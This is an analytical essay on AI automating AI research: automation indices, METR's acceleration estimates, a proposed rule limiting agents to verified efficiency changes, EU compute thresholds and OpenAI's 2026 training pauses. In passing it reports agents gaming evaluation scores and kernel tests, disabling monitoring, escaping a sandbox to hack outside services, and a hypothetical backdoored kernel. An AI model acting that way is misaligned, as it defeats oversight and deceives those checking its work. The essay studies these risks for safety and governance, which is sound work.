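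$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q),$$

which reaches 50% when $q$ is about 0.68. Claude would match the researchers overall only if they went astray about two thirds of the time.

The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more wins out of 129. Each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the progress was probably real, but its size is uncertain. The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's choice, but could only estimate the outcome of Claude's. The second set of moments shows that the judge didn't always prefer Claude's suggestions, though it could still have been slightly biased toward them.

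### Code review as the new bottleneck

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Engineers still have to review the code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, which also limited what a faster kernel could do for Gemini. Suppose an engineer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If Claude cuts the writing to half an hour, the total falls from 5 hours to 1.5, so the work goes about 3.3 times as fast. Review now takes two thirds of the time instead of a fifth. Even if the writing took no time, the work could go only five times as fast.

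Anthropic has responded by automating part of the review. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which is too few for it to replace engineers yet.

People see even less of the agents' work in progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

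An efficiency improvement that preserves behavior needs less of the researchers' scarce attention, because a verifier can compare the new output with the old. A new training objective has no old output to match, so efficiency work is easier to hand to Claude, whether or not it is also safer.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures for how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The resulting R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

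According to Mint, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic drew these figures from its own work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

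The index measures shares of work, which don't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% in no time and everything else took as long as before, development would be

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude presumably also speeds up the work it shares with people. It could also be lower if Claude does many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose people complete 100 tasks and Claude leads 35 extra ones. Claude then leads 26% of all 135 tasks, but the original 100 get done no sooner.

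Anthropic reports extra work of this kind, which is a rebound effect in labor. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

### How much faster development has become

METR tried to answer this question more directly by studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for about 11 weeks. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the assessment's main results, two of which appear below beside Anthropic's earlier figures.

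| Measure | Multiple | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, mid-2026 compared with 2024 | 8 | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Output per person with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 (median) | Poll of 130 research staff by Anthropic |
| Productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | 12 (average) | Staff estimates that METR collected, as The Indian Express reports |
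| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | METR's estimate from Anthropic's data, as The Indian Express reports |

The staff estimates are much higher than the benchmark figure. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because METR found in earlier research that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the October estimates as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them. A company also speeds up less than its individual employees do, since their faster work may have to wait for review or for chips.

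Anthropic's models gained points on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader estimate for well-specified tasks is about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

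Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 system card, published in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which did not establish a doubling. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

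Such estimates depend on where the analyst places the break between slow and fast growth, because a single strong model can make a short recent trend look steep. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how, after Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried different dates for the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the break at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold.

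METR acknowledges that the index may also overstate how much the models have improved in general, because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify. Claude has the clearest feedback on those same tasks. A company could double the growth rate of its score without getting any faster at deciding what to study.

METR reached its own conclusions, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. If he is right that they could help other developers, the best evidence on this question may stay private for as long as it is useful.

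### Faster progress before full automation

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people only set the direction.

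By Amdahl's law, if setting the direction took 10% of research time and AI did the other 90% instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and people would still choose every project. The gain would be smaller in practice because experiments take chip time, but faster training code shortens them.

METR also criticized the main evidence, a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "less than 50%", so employees who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as those who thought it was 49%. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a research field.

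By November, METR was less reassured about the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration under way at the time, as KSL noted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

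### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace could be a one-time gain, or the pace could keep rising. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what would make it keep rising even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

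Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency changes the rate of new improvements by $a$ percent directly and raises AI capability by $c$ percent. Each 1% rise in capability then raises the rate of improvements by $b$ percent. Progress accelerates by itself if

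$$a + bc > 1.$$

The total must exceed one because, at higher efficiency, the same percentage growth requires a larger absolute improvement. With $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.8$ and $c = 0.5$, the total is 0.8, so growth slows unless a company keeps adding researchers or chips. If AI becomes more useful for research and $b$ rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and growth speeds up even if the company adds neither.

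Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. They estimate that to meet the condition, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%. Over ten points, productivity would grow about fourfold at 15% per point and about 2.4-fold at 9%.

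The 9% is based on engineers' reported productivity gains, so the true figure is lower if they overestimate how much AI helps them. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. They published the estimate in September, before METR's findings on Anthropic. Those findings don't contradict it, because a company can double its pace while its progress still depends on adding more chips.

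Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI improves quickly at some kinds of optimization but not at others that research needs. The training-code test measures one of the kinds at which AI improves quickly. How much a 52-fold gain on that test helps the rest of research depends on what is in short supply. If researchers are waiting for chips, faster code lets them run more experiments. If they lack good ideas or the time to judge results, the extra experiments may just add to the backlog.

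## A proposal to automate only efficiency work that tests can verify

Efficiency work is easier to automate than research without a clear score, and automating it may also be safer. A laboratory could therefore let AI speed up its software as much as possible while people stay in charge of what the model learns. The laboratory would gain much of the benefit of AI engineers without letting AI design its own successor.

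### The rule and similar proposals

Stated precisely, the rule has two parts:

1. An AI agent may merge a change to the laboratory's software without human review if the change makes the software faster or cheaper and passes a verifier.
2. People decide on every change to the data, the training objective and the architecture.

No researcher or company appears to defend exactly this rule. It is a construction for analysis, based on proposals that people do defend.

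One of these comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the full account of Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that researchers have time for "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". But they would hand over any work that a program can score, even if it changes what a model learns. Their agents invented new training methods, which is work the rule reserves for people.

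*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) proposes a similar division for social science. Fixed code prepares the data and computes the estimates, while people decide which question to research, how to identify causes, and whether to publish. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) recommends human checkpoints between the phases of a project, where errors are most likely to spread. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes training AI to collaborate with human researchers.

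AI companies plan to go much further than the rule allows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) says that the leading companies expect agents to develop their own successors without any human involvement by 2027 or 2028. A company that adopted the rule would have to abandon or postpone this plan.

### One speed-up and three ways to use it

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of compute and uses 200 for its main training run and 800 for everything else, such as experiments and serving users. An agent then makes all of the software 1.5 times as fast, and the change passes the verifier. The same chips can now do work that used to take 1,500 units, so the laboratory has 500 extra units to allocate. The table gives three ways to use them, with all work measured at the old speed.

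| Use of the saving | Bill | Main run | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bill | 667 | 200 | 800 |
| Larger main run | 1,000 | 700 | 800 |
| More of everything else | 1,000 | 200 | 1,300 |

The laboratory can cut its bill by a third, make the main run 3.5 times as large, or do about 1.6 times as much other work. The main run can grow by more than the speed-up because it also receives the compute saved on everything else. The original Chinchilla fit predicts about 18% less reducible loss for a run 3.5 times as large, but only 6% less for a run 1.5 times as large.

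The code change is identical in all three cases, and the laboratory's budget isn't one of the verifier's test inputs, so the result is always the same. Even a proof that the two programs agree on every possible input wouldn't distinguish the cases. Unlike a rule on code changes, a rule on the size of whole training runs could treat the larger main run differently.

The rule doesn't assign this choice to anyone. Running more experiments doesn't change the main model's data, objective or architecture. A larger main run usually involves more parameters, which people would have to approve, but a longer run on the same mix of data might not count as a change. If the scheduling software gives idle chips to the next job in the queue, nobody decides how to use them. If agents submit most of those jobs, a verified speed-up automatically gives them more compute. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that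 companies report how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion.

### The case for the rule

Errors in efficiency work are comparatively easy to find and undo. An engineer who finds a bug in a new kernel can restore the old one. By contrast, if a model turns out worse months after researchers change its training objective, they may struggle to separate the effect of the objective from everything else they changed.

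Restoring the old kernel isn't always enough, because the faulty one may already have affected a model's parameters. The laboratory then has to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat part of the run, which is expensive but possible. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) worries about an unrecoverable failure, in which a strongly superhuman model resists correction and prevents its own replacement. A bad kernel seems much less likely than a bad objective to cause such a failure.

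A laboratory can also measure a verifier's error rate before relying on it. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) have experts grade a selection of AI outputs, then use the grades to set how strict the verifier is and how many attempts the AI gets. In their test on financial questions, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to about 24% as the experts graded more answers, while the error rate among released answers stayed at about 1.2%. Engineers could grade a sample of AI-written kernels in the same way.

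The rule also gives AI less room to shape its successor's aims. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that optimizes kernels, which affects only how efficiently models run, with the automated researcher that companies hope to build, which could influence how a company trains and tests its next model. A misaligned automated researcher, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could pass those aims on to that model. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a misalignment cycle, because each generation of agents would build a more capable one with the same fault.

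An agent that only writes kernels has no authorized way to pick the training examples or the reward, but it might find an unauthorized one. For example, it could write a kernel that works normally except on one 32-bit pattern. A verifier that tried a million random patterns would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting that pattern. A proof that covers all inputs would catch this.

The agent also needs chips and access to code while it searches, but the rule covers only the changes it merges. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. The laboratory would therefore have to isolate the agent during its search as well as test the result.

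The rule also gives people more time for decisions that still need them. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared automated research systems' choices with those of human researchers and found the largest differences in the early decisions of a project. This is weak evidence that people should keep making those decisions, because a choice that differs from a human's may be just as good. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in The Decoder, even thinks researchers at the major laboratories trust their own intuition too much. But he also doubts that AI's progress on easily verified tasks will carry over smoothly to less measurable ones, which supports the rule.

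### What the verifier leaves open

Someone has to decide what counts as a speed-up. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), agents pursue nine efficiency goals for language models, each with a minimum standard of quality. A program that combined selected ideas from these searches could improve the model's quality, either because some ideas changed how the model learned or because the program used the saved compute for more training. A verifier that checks only for a drop in quality would accept the program in either case.

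A stricter verifier compares the outputs directly, but it still misses errors on inputs that nobody tried, and small accepted differences have ruined reinforcement learning runs. Differences can also accumulate over many changes. Suppose the verifier allows each change to raise the loss by 0.1% over the previous version. After 50 changes, the loss could be 5% higher:

$$1.001^{50} \approx 1.051.$$

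Each of those changes would have passed. Comparing each new version with a fixed original prevents this drift, but people have to approve a new original whenever they change the architecture.

The best reply is that people can settle such questions in advance. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes this for checking AI-produced research results. A published rule settles every doubtful interpretation before any tool runs, so the software can't pick the one that is easiest to confirm. The paper describes this as moving human decisions "to the boundaries of a run rather than removing them". A laboratory could likewise fix the tolerance and the range of test inputs before the search begins. One decision would then cover thousands of kernels, so people would have far fewer to make, although the tolerance could still be wrong.

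Wen and colleagues found it hard to write a reliable test in advance. Their agents could submit predictions to a separate program that returned a score. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. On the coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, which gave them the answers without help from the weak supervisor. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

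Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Wen and colleagues conclude that its bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. In their case, automating well-specified work left people with the harder task of specifying it. A test of running time takes less work to design than a test of supervision, but agents have also passed kernel tests without doing the intended work.

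The agents still saved the researchers time in this experiment, because understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. The researchers also tried two of the ideas on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both math and coding, while the other worked only on math. A third idea, which they tried on a production model, gained half a percentage point, which could have been noise.

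By contrast, no test could settle the allocation decision, even in principle, because whether a 700-unit main run is better than 1,300 units of other work depends on what the laboratory wants. Critics of the rule can fairly say that it moves the most important choice outside what the verifier can check.

Defenders of the proposal can answer that it is better for a person to make such a choice openly than for an AI agent to make it unnoticed. When a manager enlarges the main run, colleagues and board members can ask why. An agent could make the same choice gradually, through thousands of small requests for chips. Pistillo and colleagues expect misalignment to be harder to detect in high-level decisions than in narrow tasks. In one of their examples, an agent uses compute to improve its own hacking skills so that it can get around the company's safeguards.

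This reply is convincing about who should allocate the saved compute, but people outside the company won't necessarily know what those humans decide. Google's engineers presumably know what happened to the training time that AlphaEvolve saved, but Google hasn't said. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions they will never delegate, such as approving large training runs. They note that Anthropic is considering human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones. Companies could add the allocation of saved compute to such a list with little difficulty.

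### More decisions in less time

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions to review in the same time. The rule removes part of this review work because nobody has to read the kernels. Lermen's estimates suggest how much reading full automation would require. Ten thousand agents each writing 1,000 tokens a second would produce about $10^{12}$ tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read about $10^{8}$ words a day.

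Faster code can still leave people with more results to judge. Suppose researchers spend a share $e$ of their time on efficiency work and hand all of it to AI. Their time for judgment grows by a factor of $1/(1-e)$. If the laboratory puts all 500 extra units into other work, and decisions grow in proportion to that work, there are 1.625 times as many decisions. The time available for each one changes by a factor of

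$$\frac{1}{1.625\,(1-e)}.$$

With $e = 0.2$, people have 23% less time per decision. They would have more time per decision only if efficiency work used to take up over 38% of their day. If the laboratory cuts its bill instead, the number of decisions stays the same and each one gets 25% more time. So whether the rule frees people for judgment also depends on how the laboratory uses the savings.

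People can also formally keep a decision that AI makes in practice. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which describes the development of a language model, analyzes 769 task records from 56 participants and finds that agents often proposed the methods, while people kept most of the final decisions. A researcher who picks one of three objectives suggested by an agent obeys the rule, but the agent still chose the options.

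In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) warns that people who only approve steps may stop understanding them and let the process continue because the AI argues that it's safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labeled the defendant high-risk. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favor. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway.

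Automation could also erode engineers' skills. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that it can leave people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that prepares them for those. An engineer who hasn't written a kernel for two years may no longer know which tolerance is reasonable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recommends regular practice without AI, like the manual flying that pilots do in training. It also warns that unstructured human review of a stronger system makes results worse and creates false assurance. This supports the rule, which doesn't require people to review kernels that a verifier can check better.

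To check whether reviewers are really judging proposals, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a laboratory slip in some with deliberate flaws and count how many the reviewers reject. Airport security in the United States already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

It's harder to answer the objection that the rule becomes more difficult to keep as it succeeds. Once AI has sped up the other steps, the human ones hold up the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Suppose a project needs six weeks of computing and four weeks of human decisions. Removing the human decisions would make it 1.67 times as fast, cutting it from ten weeks to six. If a verified 1.5-fold speed-up first reduces the computing to four weeks, removing the human decisions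 would make the project twice as fast, cutting it from eight weeks to four. Each success under the rule thus gives the laboratory a stronger reason to abandon it. Competition adds to the pressure, and because the rule is voluntary, little counters that pressure except that a clear rule makes violations obvious.

### Why capability work may outrun alignment work

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research. Capability research has clear scores, such as the share of coding problems a model solves. Properties like honesty or willingness to accept correction are hard to define, and a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. Anthropic's Mythos model mentioned being tested in about 1% of test transcripts, but probes of its internal activity detected this awareness in 29%.

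Running time is one of the clearest scores, so the rule automates work that Lermen expects to advance quickly anyway. It also reserves changes to objectives and data for people, and alignment research depends heavily on such changes. Under a strict reading of the rule, AI could speed up the training of a more powerful model but couldn't change the objective to make that model more honest.

This part of the problem is easy to fix by limiting the rule to what agents merge into the laboratory's main models, as the rule's first part suggests. Agents could then run alignment experiments like the one by Wen and colleagues, and people would decide whether to use the results.

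Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more optimistic than Lermen about automating alignment research. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), he divides research by how people can evaluate it. A score measures progress in "number go up" research, such as lowering a model's loss. People judge ideas in "normal science", such as biology, through experiments and predictions. They evaluate "conceptual" research, such as philosophy or an overall safety strategy, mostly by thinking and arguing. Speeding up a kernel belongs in the first group, while alignment research includes all three.

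Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to get better at evaluating AI's work, since poor evaluation also holds back capability research and the automation of other sciences. AI that can do alignment experiments could test ways of evaluating conceptual work. He is less confident about evaluating conceptual work, where people often disagree for a long time. He also considers it extremely important that developers be able to hold back on capabilities.

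The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives both of them some support. It turned an open alignment problem into a score, and agents then made rapid progress, as Carlsmith would hope. But the agents also gamed the score, and an idea that worked on small models did not clearly improve a large one. Lermen's prediction is more likely to hold for the next few years, because efficiency work already has good tests, which much of alignment research still lacks.

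How far capabilities pull ahead depends partly on how much verified speed-ups can add. Lermen combines two trends, a doubling of the world's AI computing capacity every 7 months and a halving of the compute needed for a given performance every 8 months. Together they double effective compute about every 3.7 months:

$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{1}{7} + \frac{1}{8}, \qquad \tau \approx 3.7.$$

At that pace, a one-time 1.5-fold speed-up equals about two months of progress. Even the 2.5-fold speed-up possible from 40% utilization equals only about five months, after which the agent would have to wait for new chips. Lermen's simplest model of runaway progress assumes that AI can keep improving AI in proportion to its current ability, but speed-ups on a given chip can't sustain that.

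The saved compute can still speed up the search for better algorithms, even if people choose every one of them. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes a similar argument about AI that does only the engineering work.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, describes a case where a bottleneck would limit this effect, much as in Amdahl's law. If a team spends half its time on code and half on ideas, and every project needs both in the same proportion, reducing coding time to zero could at most double the team's output. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

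The laboratory could also spend the saving on alignment. If it had been spending 40 of its 800 other units on alignment research, adding all 500 extra units would raise that to 540, or 13.5 times as much. The verifier's result would be the same. But alignment research may not be limited by compute. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the agents were cheap to run, and the main difficulty was designing a test they couldn't game.

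Lermen's argument therefore defeats the claim that the rule keeps capabilities and alignment in balance. It is a weaker case for dropping the rule and automating everything, because capability research would still be easier to score and AI could then change the algorithms too.

### Safer per change and safer overall

A verifier can make each change safer while the total number of errors goes up. In Cho and Sun's test, the error rate among answers released without review stayed at about 1.2% as the share released rose tenfold. Out of 1,000 questions, the early version would release 25 answers with 0.3 errors on average, and the later version would release about 242 with 2.9 errors. Their method controls the error rate, but the organization has to decide how many errors it can accept.

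For a laboratory, the expected number of serious errors in a year is roughly

$$np + mq,$$

where $n$ is the number of verified changes, $p$ is the chance that one is faulty, $m$ is the number of decisions that no test can check, and $q$ is the chance that one of those is wrong. A good verifier lowers $p$. It does nothing directly for $q$, and the speed-ups it approves can raise $m$.

Suppose engineers make 100 speed-ups a year, of which 2% are faulty, and 50 major decisions, of which 4% are wrong. That is two faulty speed-ups and two wrong decisions, or four errors in total. Agents then make 1,000 speed-ups a year, of which only 0.1% are faulty, so the number of faulty speed-ups falls to one. If the laboratory uses the saving to run more experiments, it has to make about 81 major decisions. People have less time for each and get 5% of them wrong, which is about four errors. The total rises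 to five, even though each speed-up is 20 times less likely to be faulty. If the laboratory spends less instead, it still makes 50 major decisions, and the total falls to three.

These figures are invented, and they weight every error equally. A bad training objective for a powerful model could do far more harm than a wrong kernel, so the unverified decisions should probably be weighted more heavily. Any mistake also does more harm in a more capable model, which matters most if the laboratory puts the saving into its main run.

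The rule is probably safer than letting AI change objectives and architecture too. Whether it is safer than leaving efficiency work to engineers depends on how the laboratory uses the saved compute. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk behind it. A line between kernels and objectives is very concrete, and a laboratory could respect it while training much more powerful models than before. To make the rule safer overall, the laboratory would also have to set limits on the use of the saved compute before the agent starts work, for example by keeping the main run at 200 units until people have reviewed the case for a larger one.

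## Compute thresholds and training pauses when computation gets cheaper

A limit on a laboratory's main training run must be set in a unit such as dollars, chip-hours, electricity or operations. Faster code lets a chip do more operations per hour, so it can push a run over a limit on operations without changing the number of chip-hours used.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations in total. The provider of such a model takes on extra obligations, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or being expected to meet it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also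 designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Suppose a developer plans a run of $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations on Nvidia H100 chips at 30% utilization. Each chip performs about 300 trillion operations a second, so the run takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. At two dollars an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that costs about 11 million dollars. The engineers then double the code's speed. If the developer uses the same number of chip-hours, the run now takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and crosses the threshold. The cost is the same and the electricity use is roughly the same, so the speedup would not push the run over a limit on money, chip-hours or power.

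Now suppose the code stays as it was, but researchers find a learning algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the operations.

| | Original run | Code twice as fast | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 5.6 million | 5.6 million | 5.6 million |
| Cost | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| Operations | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | $6 \times 10^{24}$ |
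| Operations the old algorithm would need for an equally good model | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |

The faster code and the better algorithm produce equally good models, but the law presumes systemic risk only for the one trained with faster code. An operation threshold handles improvements like faster code, which don't by themselves change the model's behavior, fairly well. If the developer keeps the saving, the count stays at $6 \times 10^{24}$, as it should, because the model is the same. If the developer spends the saving on more computation for the run, the count rises.

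The crossing can also happen partway through a run. If the engineers install the faster code after a share $s$ of the chip-hours, the total in units of $10^{24}$ is

$$6s + 12(1-s),$$

which exceeds 10 whenever $s$ is below one third. A code change in the first third of the run would then oblige the developer to notify the Commission.

However, the count covers one model at a time. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its first large pre-training run and generally treats the model as the same one from then on. A laboratory could use its saved compute to train hundreds of small experimental models without any of them coming near $10^{25}$.

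### Better algorithms under a fixed threshold

Training DeepSeek-V3 took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that comparable models took about ten times as many, which would put them well above it. Models of similar ability can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

If the operations needed for a given performance fall by a factor of three each year, as Epoch's data suggest, a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations two years from now will match one that would take $9 \times 10^{25}$ today. To keep covering models as good as today's $10^{25}$ model, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ in two years. More developers would then cross it, because smaller companies could also afford to train models that good.

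Freshfields notes that the Commission may revise the threshold or add benchmarks. Benchmarks can detect the effect of a better algorithm, but only once there is a model to test. A developer can calculate the number of training operations before the run starts, which is a good reason to keep that number as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that even without a formal threshold, courts and regulators could use training compute as a proxy for risk.

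The Commission's guidelines do close one loophole. A developer could make a smaller model from a large one by training the smaller one on the large model's outputs (distillation) or by storing the large model's parameters in fewer bits (quantization). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the smaller model's compute count includes the compute of the original.

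As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't estimate the original compute and the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. DeepSeek-V3's whole training run used about that much compute, so most modifications will stay far below the limit.

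### Recomputation and number formats

BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* mentions that an annex to the guidelines covers how to estimate training compute. In general, a developer can use the formula $C \approx 6ND$ or multiply the chips' peak speed by their utilization and running time. The two estimates differ when a program repeats work, as FlashAttention does. Some programs repeat the entire forward pass, which raises the formula's six operations (two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass) to eight. A run of $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the formula would then take about $1.07 \times 10^{25}$ on the chips. Counting the repeated operations would put the run over the threshold, even though they don't improve the model.

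Lower precision causes a different problem, because a plain count of operations treats an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one. A developer that doubles its speed by switching to 8-bit numbers and uses the same number of chip-hours therefore doubles its count. If rounding errors make each operation less useful, the count will slightly overstate the gain.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

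OpenAI has paused particular training runs without setting a compute threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

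OpenAI's two main stated reasons were the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level. By then OpenAI had tightened security and, on August 28, restarted the large run, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

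A second pause came in September after an agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI then canceled the release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest in tests than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. The company hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so canceling the release did not end the training.

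None of these explanations includes faster or cheaper training as a cause. OpenAI wrote in August that "rapid progress in our internal research" had added urgency, which could include efficiency gains, but it gave no details. The pauses were responses to what models had done or might be able to do, so they would have made as much sense if the training code had been slow.

Efficiency can still shorten the delay that a pause causes. Suppose a laboratory postpones a 30-day run by 14 days, and its engineers use the time to make the code 1.5 times as fast. The run now takes 20 days, so it finishes only four days late. A laboratory can also use the compute it saves for safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, which a 1.2-fold speed-up would offset.

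### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational.

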